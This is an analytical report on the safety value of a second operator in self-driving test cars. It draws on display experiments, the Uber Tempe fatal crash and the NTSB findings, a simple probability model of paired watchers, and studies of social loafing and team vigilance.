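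Wang and colleagues argue that the displays still helped indirectly. In their analysis, drivers with any of the three displays rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers who gave higher ratings were more likely to take over. But the drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a crash may well remember having been aware of the danger, so the ratings may partly result from success. For the planned-path display, the estimated benefit through awareness (0.33) and the estimated direct effect (−0.34) also almost cancel each other out, although the direct estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

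The study had too few drivers per display to show that displays are useless. Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The displays had a clearer effect on trust. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 21 points higher. The average rating across the study was 46. Trust rose even though the system was failing about every five minutes. If second operators react the same way, seeing many sensible-looking plans could make them less suspicious of the next one. More information wasn't always better, since drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path.

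The timing results suggest that an operator could have helped by reporting some hazards early. On average, drivers took control with only about 1.1 seconds to spare, too late for anyone to start a call-out, but each hazard, or a clue to it, had been visible for at least eight seconds. An operator could have reported roadworks with no box around them on the display well before the car reached them. The operator could not have reported a pedestrian who was still behind a parked car, because neither the system nor the crew could have seen them yet.

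The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises an earlier simulator experiment that found a clear benefit from showing the plan continuously. One group of drivers saw pointers that always marked where the car would be one, two and three seconds later. The other group saw a notice only when the planned path changed. Near the end of a 20-minute drive, the system failed to detect an obstacle in the car's path. With the pointers, 19 of 21 drivers avoided it, compared with 13 of 23 with the notices. Drivers with pointers also took hold of the wheel earlier, on average 4.0 seconds before the collision point rather than 2.2 seconds.

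In the experiment, 10% of the drivers with continuous pointers crashed, compared with 43% of those with notices, a reduction of about 78%. Every driver had a display, so the experiment didn't measure how many collisions a display prevents. The Department claims in its summary that the displays can reduce collisions by 56 to 90%, but those percentages are the shares of drivers in the two groups who avoided the obstacle.

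The pointers showed the plan only three seconds ahead, yet drivers took hold of the wheel an average of four seconds before the collision point. They were probably reacting to the lack of a planned swerve rather than to a pointer on top of the obstacle. To recognize that a swerve is missing, a person has to see both the obstacle on the road and the plan on the display. These drivers could see both with little eye movement because the pointers were on a head-up display in front of them.

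Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) tested a similar idea in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, with the path projected on the windscreen. The reasoning in *Walking the Line*, an abstract from a student project that Jung led, is that a driver who can see that the planned route runs into something may take over in time even if the system issues no alert. Wang and colleagues report that the projected path improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

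A display can also show how certain the system is. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier work on such displays, including a study in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both awareness and trust. But abstract symbols may hide where the uncertainty comes from. That would be a serious drawback for a second operator, who has to tell the driver where to look, not just that the system is uncertain.

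The same review reports that showing the vehicle's own planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. This is a reason to show those predicted paths only to the second operator, who wouldn't have to be ready to steer while handling the extra load.

It is unclear how well these results apply to a two-person crew. A second operator can give the screen much more attention than a driver and learns with practice what a normal picture looks like. But Wang's and Jung's displays put the information over the view of the road, so a pedestrian without a box, or a path that ran into a pedestrian, was visible at a glance. An operator with a laptop has to look up, find the same place on the road and look down again.

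Failures were also far more frequent than in mature test vehicles. George and colleagues' drivers faced one in every automated run, each lasting less than two minutes. At Templeton's hypothetical rate of one error in 5,000 miles, a crew averaging 30 mph would drive about 167 hours between errors. Someone who expects another failure within minutes is probably much more alert than that crew would be, so even the favourable results may overstate what an operator would catch after months of uneventful driving.

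## What does the Tempe crash show about removing the second person?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was alone in the car. Uber had put a second operator beside the driver until the previous autumn, which raises the question of whether a second operator would have prevented the crash. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's logs, video of the driver and records of her phone use.

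### From two operators to one

Uber began carrying passengers in its test cars in 2016 with two employees aboard, according to Uber's Eric Meyhofer in Claims Journal. The second operator, whom Uber called an "event tagger", used a laptop to monitor the vehicle's path and note unexpected actions by the system or unusual events on the road.

In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. A tablet it had fitted in the centre of the dashboard let the driver tag an event with one or two touches while the car was moving. If the driver took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the system. A spokeswoman told WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, that the new interface often made the laptop work unnecessary. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it increase the number of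 test vehicles.

The second operator did more than take notes, which weakens Uber's reasoning. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, the job included identifying abnormal driving, which the tablet couldn't do. In Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, current and former employees said that the second person had also handled the car's requests to identify objects on the road, and that one person now had to do everything.

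The driver in the crash had started her training as an event tagger in the summer of 2017 and switched to working alone on 25 October. By the night of the crash, she had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times in automated mode. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

### The last six seconds

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her at each moment.

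| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
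| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The changing labels did more harm than a single wrong label might have. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it assigned vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of continuing along it. It assigned unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but the system repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of sideways movement.

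At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the system did not alert the driver.

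The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, along with a plan to slow down gently. The system would brake up to its maximum limit only if doing so could prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere.

The driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB relied on the streaming records and the direction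 of her gaze to conclude that it had distracted her.

While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. One lap before the crash, she looked there for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

### How much time an attentive driver had

The NTSB found that nothing blocked the driver's view of the pedestrian from the moment the system detected her. But the car was then coming out of a curve, and drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their travel lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian. By then she was entering the lane to the car's left, where an attentive driver would normally have been looking.

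In police tests, the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the system first detecting the pedestrian. It summarised this as two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. In the earlier illustrative timings for call-outs, a driver who sees a danger directly needs 1.5 seconds, so an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash.

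The NTSB's figures appear to understate the margin. They match the result of subtracting the full 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before the impact. But in that time a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the deceleration in the police tests, this car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in roughly 1.1 seconds without hard braking. The driver could therefore have started full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact and still stopped just short of the pedestrian, ignoring the brief delay before brakes reach full force.

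A simulation by Volvo supports the same conclusion. Volvo modelled 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

### Could a second operator have prevented it?

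Any answer is an inference, but the timeline rules out some possibilities. The earlier illustrative timings give about 3.0 seconds from a clue appearing on a display to the driver acting on a call-out. If the second operator sees the danger through the windscreen, the total drops to 2.7 seconds because there is no display delay. The following results apply these timings to the Tempe crash.

| What the second operator notices | Available from | Driver brakes |
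|---|---|---|
| Predicted path partly in the car's way | 1.5 s before impact | 1.5 s after impact |
| Label switching back and forth | 3.8 s before | 0.8 s before |
| Pedestrian seen from the straight | 3.9 s before | 1.2 s before |
| Pedestrian seen from the curve | 5.6 s before | 2.9 s before |

An operator who relied on the predicted path would have reacted far too late. For most of the approach, the display would have been reassuring, because the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still or continue along the next lane. The planned path would have looked safe for even longer, because 1.5 seconds before impact the system still planned to steer around her.

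The unstable label was an earlier clue, as it began switching 3.8 seconds before impact. A call-out then would have come too late for the car to stop, but if it had led to full braking 0.8 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed from 39 mph to roughly 20 mph. This assumes the operator saw the first switch as a warning. If labels often changed for harmless objects, an experienced operator would probably have waited for more evidence or ignored the changes. The NTSB gives no figures for how often labels changed.

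It is also unclear whether the second operator could have seen the labels. When Uber launched its passenger service in 2016, the laptop displayed data and images from the car's sensors. The NTSB says only that the event tagger used the laptop "to monitor the vehicle's path". Its operations report lists the co-pilot's duties without mentioning a laptop, and its vehicle automation report describes the tablet but not the laptop's screen. The tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. During the last 19 minutes it displayed nothing that needed the driver's input, so it did not prompt the driver to help identify the pedestrian.

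Looking at the road would have been more useful than either kind of display. A second operator who saw the pedestrian as soon as the car reached the straight, and shouted immediately, might have given the driver barely enough time to stop. An operator who noticed the pedestrian earlier would have had over a second more. In both cases, the driver, who was looking at her phone, would have had to react to the shout as quickly as if she had been watching the road. She might have looked for the danger before braking, although even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The second operator might also have been typing a note or watching the laptop at the time, since the job required both.

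A colleague's presence could also have helped long before the last six seconds, by discouraging the driver from streaming a show. A second operator would have had most of the 39-minute trip to notice the phone and speak up. This seems the most likely way a second person would have prevented the crash, because it doesn't depend on perfect timing.

The way Uber enforced its rules gives this idea some support. Operators could be fired for using a phone at the wheel, and the company encouraged them to report colleagues who broke its safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Supervisors could also check video from inside the cars, but they rarely did, and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. A driver working alone had no colleague in the car to make such a report, so removing the second operator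 probably weakened the video checks too.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber used two operators per vehicle for part of this period and one for the rest, but the NTSB doesn't say how many violations happened under each arrangement. Even with those numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because operators in pairs may break the rules less often but be reported more often when they do.

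Former operators thought that having a second person in the car had made a difference. Ian Bennett, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh in 2016 and 2017, said in an article copied by the AI Incident Database that "it was easy to get complacent" without a second person's eyes on the road, especially as the car improved. He and two other former operators agreed that more attention to human factors could have prevented the death. They had done the job, but they were speaking after the crash, when its causes were easier to see. A second person could also have grown used to the car driving well, or tolerated the operator's phone use.

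### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB criticised Uber's decision to remove the second operator. It found that the decision had increased the demands on the remaining driver, even though the tablet made tagging simpler, and had removed a layer of safety redundancy. In its view, the second operator could have detected a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, and also served as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

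The evidence from the crash is mainly about the loss of redundancy. A lone driver has to look away from the road to use the tablet, but the Tempe driver tagged her last event more than 19 minutes before the impact, so tagging wasn't what distracted her.

The NTSB didn't mention crew size in its formal statement of probable cause. It attributed the crash to the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

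In its detailed findings, the NTSB concluded that the decision to use one operator had made the effects of Uber's weak oversight worse. This links crew size to one of the contributing factors, but it is a weaker claim than saying that removing the second operator caused the crash.

Some critics think the NTSB put too much of the blame on the driver. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, objects that the NTSB named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributing factor. It argues that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in a person's head rather than in the circumstances. BTW Media emphasises that Uber's managers had practical control, since they chose the routes and maximum speed and decided whether to use one operator or two and how often supervisors would check the video.

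Visual Expert also attributes such judgments to hindsight bias. The same bias can make a second operator seem more useful than they would have been. Knowing that a pedestrian was crossing, we can easily picture a colleague looking up at the right moment, but a real operator would have had no particular reason to look up then.

The second person was also only one of several missing protections. Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, according to the company's simulation. After the crash, Uber ran the sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that the system would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Each company was testing its own product, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy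 pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber could therefore have kept a crew of one and still prevented this death by other means.

### Thirty-seven earlier incidents

Comparing crash rates before and after Uber removed the second person could have shown more than this one crash does. Uber gave the NTSB records of 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car.

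The test vehicle hit something in only two cases. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out from a bicycle lane into its path. In the other, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car.

A second operator could have done little about most of these. Warning the driver doesn't usually stop another vehicle from rear-ending the test car, unless the test car is about to brake unexpectedly. The bent post is the clearest case where an extra lookout or a call-out might have helped. The NTSB doesn't give the crew size for any of the incidents or the miles driven under each arrangement, so the records can't show whether crashes became more common after Uber switched to one operator.

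The timing of the fatal crash is weak evidence too. Uber used a single operator for about five of the 18 months covered by the records. If it drove the same distance every month and crew size made no difference to safety, a single fatal crash would still have had a 28% chance (5 ÷ 18) of happening in the single-operator period. The real chance was probably higher, since Uber made the change partly to run more vehicles.

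### The return to two people

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it confirmed plans to restart in December 2018, it said it would put two employees in the front of each car and monitor them, according to Reuters' *Uber confirms hiring of US auto safety official* (2018). Uber resumed testing on 20 December.

Uber now called both crew members "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The other still tagged events, but was now also explicitly assigned to "act as a redundant monitor" of the surroundings and the system, in the NTSB's words. Uber also trained the pair in how to communicate with each other, which it may previously have left largely to the crew.

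It is impossible to say how much safer the second person made these tests, because Uber changed so much else at the same time:

| Protection | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two, with the second also a lookout |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Tempe or Pittsburgh route | 11.2-mile loop | One-mile loop |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
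| Emergency braking | Delayed, and only if it could prevent a crash | Immediate, even if it only reduces the impact |
| Volvo's own braking system | Off during automated driving | On |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |

At the braking rate measured in Tempe, lowering the speed from 45 mph to 25 mph alone cuts a car's stopping distance from about 22 metres to 7 metres. The attention camera also did part of the second operator's job by reminding drivers who looked away for several seconds to watch the road. If crashes became rarer, any of these changes could have been responsible.

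The NTSB concluded that Uber's addition of a second operator, together with real-time monitoring of the driver's attention, "begins to address" the failures of oversight that had contributed to the crash. It didn't measure how well these precautions worked or try to separate their effects.

The NTSB also did not recommend that Uber keep using two people. Its only recommendation to the company was to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal structure for setting safety policy, managing risks, checking that precautions work and training staff. Uber expected this to take until 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. The NTSB's web page on the case gives no status for the recommendation.

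## How much should a second watcher help, and what do experiments find?

If two people each miss one hazard in 20, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in 400. A second operator in a test car will rarely help that much, because the two look through the same windscreen, they usually have different jobs, and each affects how closely the other watches. A small model shows how much these factors matter, and experiments on pairs of monitors give some idea of the real numbers.

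### A model of two watchers

Suppose a driver alone fails to act in time on a hazard with probability *p*. With a partner in the car, that probability becomes *kp*, where *k* is below 1 if the partner's presence makes the driver more attentive and above 1 if it makes the driver relax. When the driver misses a hazard, the partner also fails to catch it with probability *q*, either by not noticing it or by speaking too late. The pair therefore misses a hazard with probability *kpq*, and does better than the lone driver only if *kq* is below 1.

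The table uses a lone driver who misses 5% of hazards (*p* = 0.05). All the inputs are illustrative.

| Second person | *k* | *q* | Hazards the pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% |
| Independent lookout | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Operator looking at a screen | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Same operator, driver relaxes | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.85% |
| Same operator, driver more alert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.25% |

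An operator absorbed in a screen catches only a tenth of what the driver misses (*q* = 0.9). Even a small increase in the driver's own misses can cancel that gain, and the pair does worse than a lone driver if company raises those misses by more than about 11% (*k* above 1.11). But if company halves the driver's misses, it helps far more than the operator's warnings do. This fits the Tempe crash, where a colleague would most likely have helped by stopping the driver from streaming a show.

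Even a trained colleague could plausibly have a *q* near 0.9. Suppose the operator looks at the road 30% of the time, notices 95% of hazards while looking, and gives half of the warnings early enough. The operator then catches 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 14% of the hazards that the driver misses, so *q* is 0.86.

The second operator's value also depends on which types of error the software makes. An operator watching a perception display might miss only 30% of the errors that appear there early, such as an unsafe planned path, but 95% of the others. If one error in five appears early, *q* is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82. The same operator would therefore help more if the software's errors were mostly bad plans than if they were mostly overlooked objects.

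### Why two people miss the same things

The independent lookout in the table misses 5% of hazards whether or not the driver has seen them. Real hazards vary in difficulty, and the ones an attentive driver misses are mostly the hard ones, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes or a car hidden by glare. The second person is likely to miss those too.

Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear power stations have a standard way to allow for this, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst first estimates *N*, how often the second person would fail alone, then judges how strongly that person's failure depends on the first person's. Each level of dependence has a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. The table applies the formulas to a driver and a partner who would each miss 5%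 alone.

| Dependence | Formula for *q* | *q* when *N* = 0.05 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.098 | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.186 | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.525 | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Under the formula for moderate dependence, the second person automatically repeats the first person's failure one time in seven and works independently the other six times. Even a partner who never failed alone would miss one in seven of the hazards that the driver missed, so a second person can cut misses to a seventh at best. At high dependence, a second person can cut them only to a half.

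The fractions are conventions based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them on people in test vehicles. Using them also assumes that the second person does not change the driver's own performance, which is the same as setting *k* to 1. Under that assumption, adding a second person cannot do harm, though it may not help.

A second person can do harm if people change their behaviour because they have a backup. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman summarises three warnings about backups from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied guards at nuclear sites. Backups can fail together from a common cause, which raises *q*. People may check less thoroughly because they know others are checking, which can raise both *k* and *q*. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. For example, a safety driver might wait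 longer before taking over, trusting the operator to speak up.

### Loafing in a simulated control room

Social loafing appears even in simple physical tasks. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone, according to earlier work reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). The paper lists three conditions that make loafing more likely: nobody can tell who contributed what, the partner is good at the task, and both people's contributions are interchangeable.

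*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether people also loaf when they supervise a machine. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each person ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, drained and refilled cooling tanks, and monitored an automated controller. The controller announced the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and what it was about to do. To check it fully, the person had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds.

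Some participants worked alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring, but not the other two tasks, with a partner at the next desk. The experimenters told them that only the pair's joint result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they weren't allowed to talk.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 announcements, and those who believed they had a partner checked 85 (p = 0.03). The gap widened over the session because lone workers checked slightly more as time went on and paired workers checked slightly less. Cymek and colleagues also counted the announcements that at least one partner had checked. By that count the pairs reached 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person (p = 0.18), and most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes.

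In an experiment by Cymek and colleagues, lone workers left about 32 announcements unchecked and pairs left 19, a reduction of 40%. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but also too small to show that pairs were no better, so the results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. The sample was also smaller than it looks. The statistics for this comparison imply 36 separate scores, but there were only 36 people and some worked in pairs, so this is possible only if each pair's score was counted twice.

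The controller in this experiment never failed, so the results measure effort, not detection. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments with similar tasks in which the automation did fail. People in pairs who expected only a team result checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The pairs' combined result was no better than one person's.

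Other pairs in the 2018 experiments expected to receive feedback on their individual performance. Each member checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, and the pairs did better than single people. The promise of feedback was enough to restore the benefit of a second person, which suggests that paired workers can keep up their effort but don't always see a reason to.

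If loafing reduces everyone's detections by the same share, it does more harm to a developer with excellent safety drivers than to one with mediocre drivers. Suppose that each member of a pair finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and that their misses are independent. Two people who would each find 60% of failures alone find 45% each in a pair, and 70% between them. Two people who would each find 95% alone find 71% each in a pair, and together they miss 8.3% of failures, compared with the 5% that one would miss alone. The break-even point is a lone detection rate of about 89%, above which a pair finds fewer failures than one person.

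### Two-person flight crews

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, studied an arrangement closer to the one in a test car. They had 144 students fly a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. An automated assistant announced events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone, and gave instructions for responding. The students all knew that the assistant could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The assistant failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave bad instructions six times.

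In the crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for noticing events but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. This is much like the job of a second operator who has to tag events while keeping watch.

Two-person crews and people flying alone did not differ significantly in how many errors they made. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six bad instructions. Explaining these two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of bad instructions participants followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but made no difference to how many unannounced events they missed.

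Missed events matter most for test crews because they are the equivalent of silent failures. But Skitka and colleagues didn't record what each person was looking at, so it's unclear whether the co-pilots loafed or were busy with arithmetic. Individual feedback might help a co-pilot who was loafing, while a busy one would need less paperwork.

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a companion study with professional pilots in 2001 and found that crews made the same kinds of error. Cymek counts it as a second flight study with no team advantage, but it tested only two-person crews, so it offers a weaker comparison than the student experiment. Its findings do make it less likely that the students failed just because they were beginners.

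### Army trainees in pairs

Older experiments were more favourable to pairs, particularly when the partners could talk about what they saw. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments that the US Army funded at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1961 and 1962, with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light.

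In the first experiment, lamps failed 24 times an hour for 90 minutes. Trainees working alone detected significantly fewer failures after the first half hour. Pairs who could talk about anything, including the failures, kept up a high rate of detection for the whole 90 minutes. Other pairs could chat but not mention the failures, and each partner's score counted separately. These partners did not do significantly better than trainees working alone, and their performance also declined.

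The difference between these two kinds of pair is compatible with a benefit from calling out failures, but doesn't prove one. Bergum and Lehr gave the talkative pairs a joint score, so those pairs would have done better even if neither person had improved. Ordinary company, by contrast, produced no clear gain.

Bergum and Lehr had already reported two more experiments, in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring* (1962), that tested the effect of company alone. Each compared 20 paired trainees with 20 isolated ones. Pairing didn't significantly improve performance, whether lamps failed 24 times an hour or six. However, the scores of people who shared a booth were strongly correlated, at 0.71 and 0.77 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so partners tended to do well or badly together. Bergum and Lehr suspected that the difference between pairs came from how much they talked,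 but they hadn't measured it.

A second watcher helps less when partners tend to be similarly good at spotting hazards. Suppose half of all crews have two people who each miss 2% of hazards, and the other half have two people who each miss 8%. The average person still misses 5%, as before. Even if the partners' misses are otherwise independent, the average crew misses 0.34% of hazards (the mean of 0.02² and 0.08²) rather than 0.25% (0.05²), and most of those misses come from the weaker crews. A developer that changes partners often would spread the weaker watchers across crews, but it would also break up pairs who work well together.

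Supervision helped much more than having a partner. In another experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times in 135 minutes, watched for a while and pointed out any missed signals. These trainees detected significantly more signals than unsupervised ones. Bergum and Lehr compared errors across several studies, and their ratios are rough estimates of *k*. Trainees with a partner made 0.69 times as many errors as the isolated trainees they were compared with, and supervised trainees made 0.36 times as many.

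The difference behind the pairing figure was not significant, and a safety driver may not react to a colleague as an army trainee does to a colonel. Still, the two ratios suggest that the effect of a second watcher depends heavily on their relationship to the driver. With an operator whose *q* is 0.9 and a driver who misses 5% alone, a *k* of 0.69 would reduce the pair's misses to 3.1%, and a *k* of 0.36 to 1.6%. A second operator who is expected to speak up when the driver uses a phone or looks away from the road is closer to a supervisor than one who only types notes.

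Ten-minute breaks between half-hour watches also kept detection almost constant, and significantly better than without breaks. This only partly supports swapping seats, because a safety driver who moves to the laptop is still monitoring.

Later work has mostly agreed that teams detect more than individuals in simple watching tasks. Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues (2011), in *Team Vigilance*, found this in a simulated drone-monitoring task. Team members also worked harder than people alone, which is the opposite of loafing. They reported less distress too, which gives some support to Templeton's view that company makes a dull watch easier to bear.

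Working in a team doesn't eliminate fatigue, however. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks*, Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues (1995) had 80 people work in four-person teams on a naval command simulation for two three-hour sessions. Performance declined over time, as it does for people watching alone. It also dropped after a critical signal, which is a concern for a crew writing up an event that has just happened.

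How much a team gains also depends on how many members must respond for the team's response to count. *Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* tested this with artificial teams, assembled from the records of people who had worked alone. Teams detected the most signals when a response from any one member counted as the team's response. When every member had to respond, teams raised no false alarms, but that rule also discards anything that only one person sees. If two people each catch 95% of hazards independently, both will catch the same hazard only about 90% of the time, so a pair that had to agree would miss almost 10%, about twice as many as one person.

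Test crews fall between these rules. The driver can always act alone, but the operator's warning counts only if the driver accepts it. If the driver hesitates too long or disagrees in 30% of the cases where an attentive lookout (*q* = 0.05) shouts in time, the effective *q* rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, and the pair misses 1.7% of hazards instead of 0.25%. A rule that the driver must take over at once when the operator says "disengage" would prevent those extra misses but cause more needless takeovers.

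### One inspector after another

In the experiments so far, two people watched at the same time. In other safety work, such as reading mammograms, a second person repeats the first one's inspection later. Cymek (2024) simulated this by having participants search blurred images for the letter E and ignore the letter F. Participants moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, so Cymek could record how much of the image they examined and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E.

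Her first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, compared lone inspectors with people who believed they were the first or second member of a pair. Neither partner saw the other's results. She found no loafing. People in pairs searched for about as long as lone inspectors and found slightly more targets each, though the difference was not significant. Lone inspectors found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs together found 70.9%.

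That was better than two inspectors working alone would be expected to do if their misses were independent. Cymek says they would find 64.9% of the targets between them, but her formula gives 63.7%. The paired inspectors individually missed 50% and 54% of the targets, so if their misses were independent, they would together find about 73%, close to what they did find. This is unusually good evidence that two people can work almost independently. But each target was an E in random noise, and spotting it probably depended less on circumstances both inspectors shared than spotting a pedestrian in the glare of oncoming headlights would.

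The analysis of the second experiment included 57 people. Second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made, but the marks came from a script that was perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then marked nothing. Second inspectors searched each image for an average of 7.0 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant.

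When the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine remaining targets, about the same as lone inspectors (3.2), so a long run of correct marks had not made them noticeably worse. Pairs found 6.1, almost twice as many as one person, but also raised more false alarms, 4.3 over the session compared with 1.6. Both false-alarm numbers are small for 320 images.

Other studies that Cymek reviews found that seeing a partner's results had a larger effect. In one, people proofreading a document spent less time and missed more errors when a very reliable colleague had gone first, but not when the first person was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant where participants had several tasks at once, second checkers put in much less effort if they saw a reliable partner's results. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

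Most of these experiments can be described in the model's terms. In the table, a "miss" in the 2016 experiment is an announcement that nobody fully checked, and in the 2024 experiments it is a target that nobody found.

| Experiment | Missed alone | Missed by each person in a pair | Missed by both | Pair's misses relative to lone person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, control room | 22% | 41% | 13% | 0.60 (not significant) |
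| Cymek, results hidden | 60% | 50% and 54% | 29% | 0.48 |
| Cymek, results visible, after marks stopped | 64% | 56% and 66% | 33% | 0.51 |

The last column is *kq*. Pairs missed roughly half as many targets as individuals in the inspection experiments, and perhaps in the control room. No pair came near the twentyfold improvement of the independent lookout, mainly because each person missed so much. If two inspectors each miss half of the targets, the share they both miss can't be much less than a quarter.

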